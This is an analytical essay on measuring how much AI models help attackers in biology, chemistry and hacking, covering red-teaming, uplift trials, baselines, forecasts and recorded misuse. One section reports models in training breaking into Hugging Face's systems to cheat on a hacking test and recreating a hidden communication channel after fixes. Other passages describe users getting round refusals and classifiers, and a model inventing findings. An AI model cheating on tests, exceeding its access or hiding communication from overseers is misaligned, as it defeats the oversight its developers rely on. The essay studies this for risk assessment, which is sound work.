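In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model, often while playing an attacker, and then judge how much it would help an attacker. Usually nobody does the same work without the model, so the specialists have to imagine how far a person would have got unaided. These exercises also usually have no set endpoint, such as a finished protocol or a working sample. RAND called its exercise red-teaming, but it was a trial in the sense used here because it had random assignment and a control group.

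The amount of effort put into these exercises varies. Anthropic reports that one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity tested Opus 4.5 for two days. The specialist found some of the model's ideas credible and thought it made fewer critical errors than earlier models. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists rated uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, with two biologists giving a 3 and nobody giving a 4.

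Anthropic would treat ratings of 4 from at least a third of the specialists, with a minimum of three, as a meaningful signal that a model might have reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A numerical rule makes it harder to explain away a worrying result. But each rating is a guess about what would have happened without the model, and averaging a dozen guesses does not correct an error that the specialists share.

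Red-teaming is better than a trial at showing why a model fails. A specialist can follow up an odd answer, try an approach that no test writer had considered, and notice when a fluent plan would not work. Mythos Preview's testers found that it tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and often elaborated on a user's flawed idea without challenging it. A score of 0.64 does not show these weaknesses, but knowing about them would help anyone estimate how well a less knowledgeable user would do.

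Specialists may be poor judges of help outside their own field, though. Several of Mythos Preview's testers independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people also find it harder to spot errors in subjects they don't know. Comparing users' finished work with that of a control group would help settle this, since an illusion of help would not improve the work. Mythos 5's red-teamers also graded the feasibility of scenarios they had guided the model to produce, which gave them a reason, even if an unconscious one, to grade generously.

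### Attackers in cyber evaluations

In cybersecurity, a company may name attackers in its threat models but test only the AI model. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic described unsophisticated groups attacking poorly defended targets, and states with few resources operating like the best hacking agencies. In the tests, the model attempted hacking challenges alone, with thirty tries at each. Any conclusion about what those groups or states could do with the model was therefore an inference from its scores.

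Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds only after many tries may be of little use to novices, who need it to do the whole task, but could still help experts. This is plausible because an expert can recognise a promising partial result and complete the task. A human uplift trial could test this by giving professionals and beginners the same simulated network, with and without the model, and recording how far each person got.

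Such a trial should be much easier to run than one in a biology laboratory, because software can record every step and check whether an attack succeeded, and the organisers can reset the network for the next participant. The unaided participants' results would be especially useful for showing what each kind of attacker can already do. As models take over more of the work, aided beginners and aided professionals should get similar results, and the trial could measure how close they already are.

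### The dispute over which actor to test

Some researchers think the focus on novices is a mistake. Experts know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and can correct the model's mistakes, so they should be able to use a dangerous ability long before novices can. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will be warned only after several models have already helped experts. The most worrying actors have some relevant expertise but are stuck on a particular problem that a model's advice might be enough to solve.

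Others reply that novices far outnumber experts, and that enabling someone who could not attempt an attack before is a bigger change than helping an expert work faster. OpenAI's public warnings have also emphasized novices. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in June 2025 that its next models could increase the risk of biological weapons, especially in the hands of people with little or no scientific expertise.

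The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the argument about numbers is about which group adds more to the total risk. The United States has roughly 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology, a ratio of 1,500 to one. If both groups were equally willing to attack and would do equal damage, raising the experts' chance of success by 3 percentage points would add as much risk as raising everyone else's by 0.002 points. If an expert's attack did ten times as much damage, everyone else's chance would have to rise by 0.02 points to add the same risk.

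No trial could detect either of those rises among novices. This weakens the case for using novice trials to rule out danger, even if one believes that novices account for most of the risk. An expert trial has a better chance of finding an effect, because a large study could detect a change of several percentage points.

The argument about warning depends on the time between a model that makes experts dangerous and a later one that does the same for novices. If that gap is six months and a novice trial takes another eight months to run and publish, its warning will come more than a year after experts gained the ability. If the gap were five years, a novice trial could still give timely warning about novices, but it would not measure the danger from experts in the meantime. Nobody has measured this gap. It should shrink as using models takes less expertise, and in cybersecurity it may already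 be short.

The trials give some reason to doubt a common objection to testing experts, that they could carry out an attack anyway. Biologists with doctorates who had only the internet earned little more than a third of the available points on Anthropic's virology task, so a doctorate in biology does not guarantee the ability to do this particular work. Many of the "experts" in these trials have general training but lack a specific skill, which puts them in the middle group that the first side worries about.

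Evidence is mixed on whether experts or novices gain more from a model. In its chemical evaluations of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model performed better the more expertise its user had, and RAND's two teams with little biology background did badly despite having a model. In the plant biology exercise, however, the generalists did at least as well as the specialists. Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise. That uncertainty is a reason to run more expert trials, whichever group turns out to matter more.

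Directly comparing how much a model helps novices and experts would require a trial with four groups doing the same task, with novices and experts each split into those who use the model and those who don't. Both groups would also need the same version of the model. OpenAI's 2024 trial came close, but its novices and experts used different versions of GPT-4. It would have been too small even if they had used the same one, because detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

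### The missing laboratory trial

The mid-2026 review covered eleven trials of biological uplift and found none that had measured how much a model helps experts in a physical laboratory. The trials that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in June 2026 also assessed written work. This gap matters because a lack of manual skill held back many of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, and experts already have that skill. If poor technique kept the novices from turning good advice into results, experts could gain much more from a model in the laboratory than the novices did.

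One laboratory result suggests that this is possible. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This figure measures the improvement in the protocol, not how much better scientists would do with the model than a similar group without it.

Experts are hard to study in this way because they differ so much. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology might both qualify, and in a small trial the difference between them could easily hide the effect of the model, much as differences between teams did at RAND. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert's work with and without the model. Each expert would do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and half would use the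 model first. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and the experts who used the model first would have to learn nothing from it that helped them on the second task.

Recruiting enough people with different levels of experience and assigning them at random would also work, but would cost more. Anthropic is supporting longer-term studies of how much hands-on skill limits what people can do with a model's advice. Until someone publishes a controlled trial of experts doing laboratory work, estimates of how much models help them with it will have to combine protocols written by trained scientists with laboratory results from beginners.

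## Why the uplift estimates disagree

Estimates of how much AI models help people with biology range from a large gain to none. The results below all concern models from roughly the first eight months of 2025.

| Reported by | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's o3 alone against virologists, on written questions | o3 outscored 94% of them |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with and without models, on computer-based tasks | Accuracy of just over 17% with models and about 5% without |
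| Hong and colleagues | Novices with and without models, in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with models and 6.6% without, not a significant difference |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping "human uplift study", partly because "uplift" assumes a positive effect. Researchers would instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. The o3 result has no population of users, and it compares the model with specialists rather than with people who lack the model. The two studies of novices used many of the same models and the same comparison, the internet without AI, but measured very different outcomes.

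### Ratios and percentage points

Part of the contrast between the two novice studies depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. On the computer-based tasks, models raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, multiplying it by 3.4. In the laboratory, 69% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the internet group. That gain of 14 points is slightly larger, but the ratio is only 1.25. When 55% of people succeed without a model, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.8, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

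The comparison shows that "fourfold" and "1.25-fold" can describe gains of similar size in percentage points. This doesn't mean models helped as much in the laboratory as on a computer, because cell culture was the laboratory task on which they seemed to help most, and even there the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Estimating how many more attacks would succeed requires the difference in points, not the ratio. Readers can calculate either figure if researchers publish both groups' success rates.

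### Answers, plans and finished work

A model can greatly improve people's plans without visibly changing their finished work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and a model raises a beginner's chance of planning each one correctly from 80% to 95%. The chance of a flawless plan rises from 11% to 60%. Suppose also that the beginner has a 70% chance of carrying out each step properly, with or without the model. The chance of finishing the project then rises from only 0.3% to 1.7%.

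The ratio is 5.6 for both the plan and the finished project, but the gain shrinks from 49 percentage points for the plan to 1.4 for the finished project. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about one person with the model would be expected to finish the project, and probably no one without it, so the researchers would almost certainly report no significant effect.

This cannot fully explain the real laboratory result, because Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate makes a gain of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely. But the choice of endpoint clearly affected the impression their trial gave. The model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps but behind on completing all three core tasks, so the same trial could be reported as showing that the model helped or that it hindered.

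### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

Both studies of novices compared access to AI models with access to the internet without AI, so they measured the total benefit of AI rather than the newest models' improvement over older ones. If the comparison groups had used AI models from 2023, the gain on the computer-based tasks would probably have been smaller.

The invented example below follows four successive releases. People succeed at a task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021 and 8% of the time with the AI models of 2023. Each new release then raises the success rate by three percentage points over the best model already available.

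| Release | Success rate | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over 2023 models | Gain over latest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| B | 14% | 9 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| C | 17% | 12 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| D | 20% | 15 points | 12 points | 3 points |

Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises the success rate by at least five percentage points over the baseline. The requirement applies to release A if the baseline is the tools of 2021, but not until release B if it is the models of 2023. If the baseline is the latest rival model, the requirement applies to no release, even though people using release D succeed four times as often as people did in 2021.

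*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which every model looks acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". If companies accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, the increases from ten releases could compound to multiply the risk by 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers comparisons with existing models especially unsuitable when a developer releases downloadable weights, because it cannot withdraw them later as it could a closed model.

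There are also good arguments for a recent baseline. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI, and that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards. If attackers can already get an equally capable model with no safeguards, restricting another one may achieve little.

That last argument holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from incomplete public information, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival is more dangerous.

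A fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added since a given date, while a comparison with the latest rival model shows what a company could prevent by holding back one model. A company could reasonably want to know both, but it cannot use the comparison with a rival to show that the total risk is low.

Even an "internet only" baseline is becoming harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that search engines now include AI, much online text is AI-generated, and participants may use chatbots after hours. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one. If three in ten members of the comparison group secretly use a model, that group's success rate rises to 16% and the measured gain falls from 20 percentage points to 14. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and excluding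 them did not change any conclusions.

### What users fail to get out of a model

Novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with models tried to check the answers, and that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking can lower a score when the person checking knows much less than the model. Suppose a model alone scores 50% and a novice alone scores 5%. A novice who replaced a random half of the model's answers with their own would score 27.5%, compared with 50% for copying every answer. The real gap on one molecular biology test was about as wide.

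Participants in the laboratory trial also varied widely in how much they used the models. Some hardly used them, while the heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need more practice at prompting than a four-hour course provides. But neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, so more use of the same kind might not have helped.

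How a study handles refusals can make its uplift estimate too low or too high. Suppose a model refuses in three of ten runs and scores 70% in the other seven. Its average is 49% if refusals count as zero, but a user who rephrases the request until the model answers could reach 70%. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they ran models alone on their long virology task, so those scores may understate what a persistent user could obtain. Hong and colleagues ran their study with the safety classifiers switched off, so their results could overstate the help that an ordinary user of the released products would get.

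### Small samples and ageing models

Only nine participants in the laboratory trial completed all three core tasks, so chance could easily have changed the result. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, but it would have been 1.18 with two more successes in the model group and 0.39 with two fewer. Active Site explains the low numbers by saying that the chance of passing all three tasks is the product of the chances of passing each one. If the tasks had been independent, however, the success rates on single tasks would imply that only about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the model group would pass all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. The same able people probably also did well on all the tasks, in which case the result depended heavily on which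 group they happened to be in.

Published estimates also lag behind current models. The laboratory sessions ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. If the success rate with the latest models had risen from 5% by 1.5 percentage points a month, it would have reached about 14% by publication and 28% by December 2026. Nobody has measured the real rate of improvement in laboratory work, and it could be much slower. Benchmark scores lag less because evaluators can test a new model within days.

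### Where the disagreement is about facts

Many of the conflicting estimates could be correct at once for the same person using the same model. A novice could answer more questions correctly with a model's help, write a better plan, and still fail in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two novice studies as complementary measurements, one of knowledge and one of physical execution, and concludes that the intellectual obstacles are falling faster than the physical ones. That is plausible, although the studies' headline ratios are of different kinds and exaggerate the contrast. The article also describes a case that neither study covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment that trained staff or an automated laboratory then carries out.

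People disagree about why the laboratory novices benefited so little. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. This argument is based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, not on a measurement. But the trial gives it some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

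Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. SecureBio and RAND found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. This fits the result for molecular cloning, the only task on which the model group did worse. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for that task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

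The explanations lead to very different predictions about how much better advice would help novices. Suppose that 6% of novices succeed with a model's help. If the model's advice is right 40% of the time and novices can carry out correct advice 15% of the time, perfect advice would raise their success rate to 15%. If the advice is already right 90% of the time, novices must be carrying out correct advice less than 7% of the time, and perfect advice would hardly help. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes the first case more likely than it seemed in February 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help. Only another trial could show how much the improvement in advice raises novices' success rate.

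### What forecasters expected

The laboratory trial also provided the most direct test so far of whether people can use what they know about a model's capabilities to predict what novices will achieve. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

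| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers also overestimated success, assuming rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the errors in forecasting the model group's success rate. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' median was higher than that. Chance could explain more of the error about uplift, because the trial's 95% interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 and the medians in the table all imply ratios of 2.25 or less.

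The forecasters' medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed and had applied the same ratio, they would have predicted about 15% for the model group. By this estimate, slightly more than half of their 22-point error came from overestimating beginners, and the rest from overestimating how much the models would help them.

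The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply an uplift ratio of only 1.33, the lowest in the table. The ranking of the forecasters therefore depends on whether they are scored on success rates or on uplift. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner while judging the value of written advice fairly well. This is speculative, because there were only 17 of them and the institute warns that the differences between groups are noisy.

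Learning the results changed the forecasters' estimates of risk only slightly. The institute had also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

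After the 2025 results came out, the median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, which is much narrower than the range of true success rates compatible with the 2025 result, even before allowing for better models. The forecasters overestimated the 2025 result, and they may have overcorrected.

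### Slow trials or quick tests

The forecasting errors strengthen the case for trials, since even well-informed people could not predict the laboratory result from what they knew about the models. But a company deciding whether to release a model next week cannot wait for a trial, and a reassuring trial result from last year's models may be more misleading than a current benchmark score.

METR's proposal to run regular trials alongside the quick tests is sound, but it would take several trials of models with different test scores to learn how scores relate to trial results. The only large laboratory trial so far shows that a model can score high on the tests without having a large effect in the trial. More trials are needed to find the score at which a large effect would appear.

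A quick test can cost more than a trial. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the trial. But researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model.

METR also warns against treating a trial as conclusive. A trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it, so it may underestimate what people could do after months of practice or with better software built around the model. METR therefore calls trial results "first among equals" and wants researchers to publish their full methods and record predictions beforehand. It adds that this trial directly tested only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. METR wants pilot studies of this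 kind to start now.

In their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues recorded which stages participants completed and how they used the AI system, the internet and the laboratory equipment. The work by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests a way to use such observations in quick tests. Evaluators could give each new model the questions that real novices asked and have specialists check its advice. This would take far less time than a trial and avoid the expert phrasing of most benchmarks. However, it would miss the follow-up questions that better answers would prompt, and it could not show whether novices would carry out the advice correctly.

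Finally, METR recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The classifiers that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a trial takes eight months to run and publish and the safeguards take another six, a company that waits for the result will be unprotected for more than a year after the tested model became dangerous. Building early may mean spending money on safeguards the company doesn't need, but it also gives the company time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions by mistake.

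## What recorded misuse shows

Trials and benchmarks depend on an evaluator's guess about who would attack and how hard they would try. Records of actual misuse avoid this guess because the attackers chose their own targets, tools and models. AI companies see part of this activity on their own services, and some publish accounts of it. If capability matters most, misuse should become more serious as models improve, whoever is using them, whereas the same model should lead to very different amounts of harm depending on who uses it if the attacker matters most.

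### Who misused the models

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent typical misuse. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the other rows from the September report.

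| Actor | Skill | What the model contributed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Professional and well resourced | 80–90% of the tactical work | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Professional, with custom tools | Much of the operation, including rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Theft of hundreds of gigabytes of data |
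| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Computing students, one with an internship at a security company | A continuous search for software flaws, and mapping of targets | Theft of student data and citizens' records |
| Affiliates of an extortion gang | Criminals who may not have understood the systems they entered | Nearly all the work in one theft | Data from about 200 customers of one software company |
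| Lone French-speaking political activist | Able to direct complex software projects alone | Attack code, and a search engine for stolen personal data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Existing expertise and hardware | Guidance software, in place of human programmers | A rocket test that apparently failed |
| Researchers in five biological cases | Working scientists | From document curation to research assistance | No known harm |
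| Chinese app studio | Commercial developers | More than 4,700 fake dating personas | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Few of these people resemble the novices in the biology trials. The weapons engineers already had the hardware and knew the field. Even the undergraduates were studying computing, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The extortionists came closest to succeeding without the relevant knowledge. They gave a model a general goal, such as retrieving data from many targets, and left it to analyze each system. But they still chose the victims and knew how to make money from stolen data.

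Anthropic's cases support the claim that one capable person can now do the work of a team. They give weaker support to its broader conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The narrower claim is a problem for profiles that rank actors on a single scale, such as RAND's, which would probably have placed a lone activist near the bottom.

Someone using such profiles before 2025 could still have predicted the hackers' motives, since spies, extortionists and activists wanted the same things before AI. They could also have predicted most of the techniques, because none of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new one. They would probably have underestimated how many victims one person could handle. Tests in which models attacked simulated networks without human help gave better warning of that.

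### Whether skill predicts risk

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²).

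The number of attack techniques an account used was an equally poor guide to its risk. The Chinese state-sponsored group had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because of the software it had built around the model to link the stages of an attack. The clearest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used a model for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

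Skill may still matter despite the weak correlation. The scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether the attack succeeded, and the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught. If the company notices unskilled users mainly when they do something alarming, but notices skilled users for less alarming activity too, skill will look less important in this sample than it is among attackers in general. The ability to build tools around a model is also a skill, which Zhang's profiles list separately from knowledge of the harmful field. Trials that sort people only into novices and experts in that field would miss it.

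The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more low-skilled and mid-skilled attackers using models for live operations as well as preparation. This is consistent with harm following capability, since models improved greatly during the year, but attackers also gained a year's experience with the models, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

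### Why the most capable models hardly appear

The attackers in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used the more capable Fable or Mythos models, except in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). On a simple capability-based view, the strongest models should have appeared most often.

Restricted access explains at least part of why Mythos and Fable models are absent from the recorded misuse. The general public could not use Mythos models, and Fable had stronger safeguards. In one of the biological cases, the researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the topic on more capable ones. In another, a service for scientists sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Attackers also wanted more capable models than they could get. One Russian-speaking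 criminal, who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

A cheap model is good enough for some attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described Android malware that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, to work out where to tap on the victim's screen.

The absence of these cases is therefore weak evidence against the capability-based framing, because misuse records show what attackers achieved despite safeguards, while capability tests often estimate what a model could do without them.

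### From state hackers to a lone activist

Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in mid-September 2025. The operators chose the targets, approved the main steps and told the model that it was helping with defensive security testing. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic also found that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

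OpenAI saw less change at that point. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. That description does not fit the hacking cases of 2026. By spring, the lone activist was running a campaign with several AI agents, and by September Anthropic had seen similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that coordinates such agents.

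These dates matter to the dispute over whether to test novices or experts. Anthropic first documented this way of working in a state campaign, and an individual activist was using it well under a year later. This is only one pair of cases, and the activist may not have been a beginner. But it suggests that, in hacking, a warning about professionals may come only months before much smaller operations pose the same danger.

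Google's reports describe a similar shift. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. Google bases its belief on the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini model. In September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, Google described a suspected criminal whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents.

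AI companies' threat reports concentrate on cases that involve AI, so they are little help in estimating how much of all hacking involves it. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The espionage campaign was an early sign of change, but most successful intrusions that year still had other causes.

### Propaganda without an audience

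Influence operations support the actor-based framing more. A French advertising company used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles attracted little visible interest. A Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce material for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. Anthropic put the advertising company's operation in category two on a six-category scale of reach, and the radio operation in category four.

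A test of how well Claude writes propaganda could not have predicted that difference, because both operations had access to Claude. The radio operation also had a broadcaster, and Anthropic found the widest genuine reach when state media distributed the material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other older tools. A capability score measures only the AI's part of that combination. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that was built around a supposed expert institute and appears to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI reported another Russian operation, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports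 that much of the centre's published material was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

### More flaws and more exploited flaws

Hacking is one of the few areas where recorded harm can be compared with the growth in AI capability. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

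A steady share of 1.4% means that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the number discovered, since 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers had lacked the time or skill to use more flaws than before, the number would have stayed near 700 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. Exploitation instead seems to have kept pace with discovery, as the capability-based framing would predict.

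Harm may not double when the number of exploited flaws doubles, because one flaw may affect a single obscure product while another affects thousands of companies. Many break-ins also begin in other ways, such as fraudulent phone calls. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of the intrusions investigated in 2025 began with exploits. If those intrusions doubled and the others stayed the same, the total would rise by 32%. The exploitation figures are also provisional, because victims may not have noticed some attacks and attackers may still exploit flaws that researchers found in 2026.

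### An incident with no attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody was trying to cause harm. The models took information that helped them cheat on the hacking test they were taking. According to CSIS, models in training had coordinated to cheat several weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

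Profiles of human attackers don't cover this case. The only people involved on OpenAI's side were running a test, so a profile of them would have put their chance of attempting an attack at zero. The expected harm in the risk sum would then be zero too, however capable the models were. Shevlane and colleagues' rule works better here because it covers misalignment as well as misuse, so it doesn't require a malicious user.

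A high capability score would have shown that a break-in was possible, but not how likely it was. To estimate that likelihood, an analyst could adapt the risk sum by replacing the number of actors with the number of model runs, and the chance that an actor makes an attempt with the chance that a run goes wrong. In a hypothetical case where a million runs each have a one-in-a-million chance of a serious escape, the expected number of serious escapes is one. Estimating the chance per run requires testing how models behave when they have an opportunity to break the rules, as well as what they can do. The number of runs would have to include the company's own evaluations, since one of them caused this incident.

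### Trained people in the biological cases

Anthropic presents its five biological cases as uses that "could support biological weapons development". It describes the people involved as working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The work was dual-use, meaning it could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. One case involved gain-of-function research, which Anthropic defines as genetically altering an organism to create a new or enhanced biological property.

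The models' contribution varied between cases. In the case confined to weak models, Anthropic estimates that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The safety classifier did little to impede two further projects. This was by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting information that would give them access to known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

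The people in these cases therefore fitted a different attacker profile from the one the classifier reflected. This is a good reason to include experts and state programmes in threat models, but it is not evidence that they have caused harm with AI. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It states that it does not treat its cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

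### How rare attacks have been

Older records show how few people have attempted biological or chemical attacks, and which of them got furthest. The threshold exceedance study includes 387 chemical plots, fewer than half the number of hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed from one year at one company. The difference in scale is clear, although the comparison is loose because an account is not equivalent to a plot and secret plots may never be recorded.

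The most destructive non-state attackers had training, organisation or access to an institution. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists, ample money and its own facilities, killed more than a dozen people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths. In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon with its own medical facilities made 751 people ill in a biological attack that killed nobody. Letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001. The US Justice Department concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the material's origin.

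States have gone much further. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The historical record fits Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which a powerful actor is the more likely source of an attack when it requires many difficult steps. The record also supports testing experts and organised groups as well as beginners. But all these attacks took place without AI, so they cannot show whether beginners would still fail once a model could complete some of the steps for them.

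### Fifty thousand people without filters

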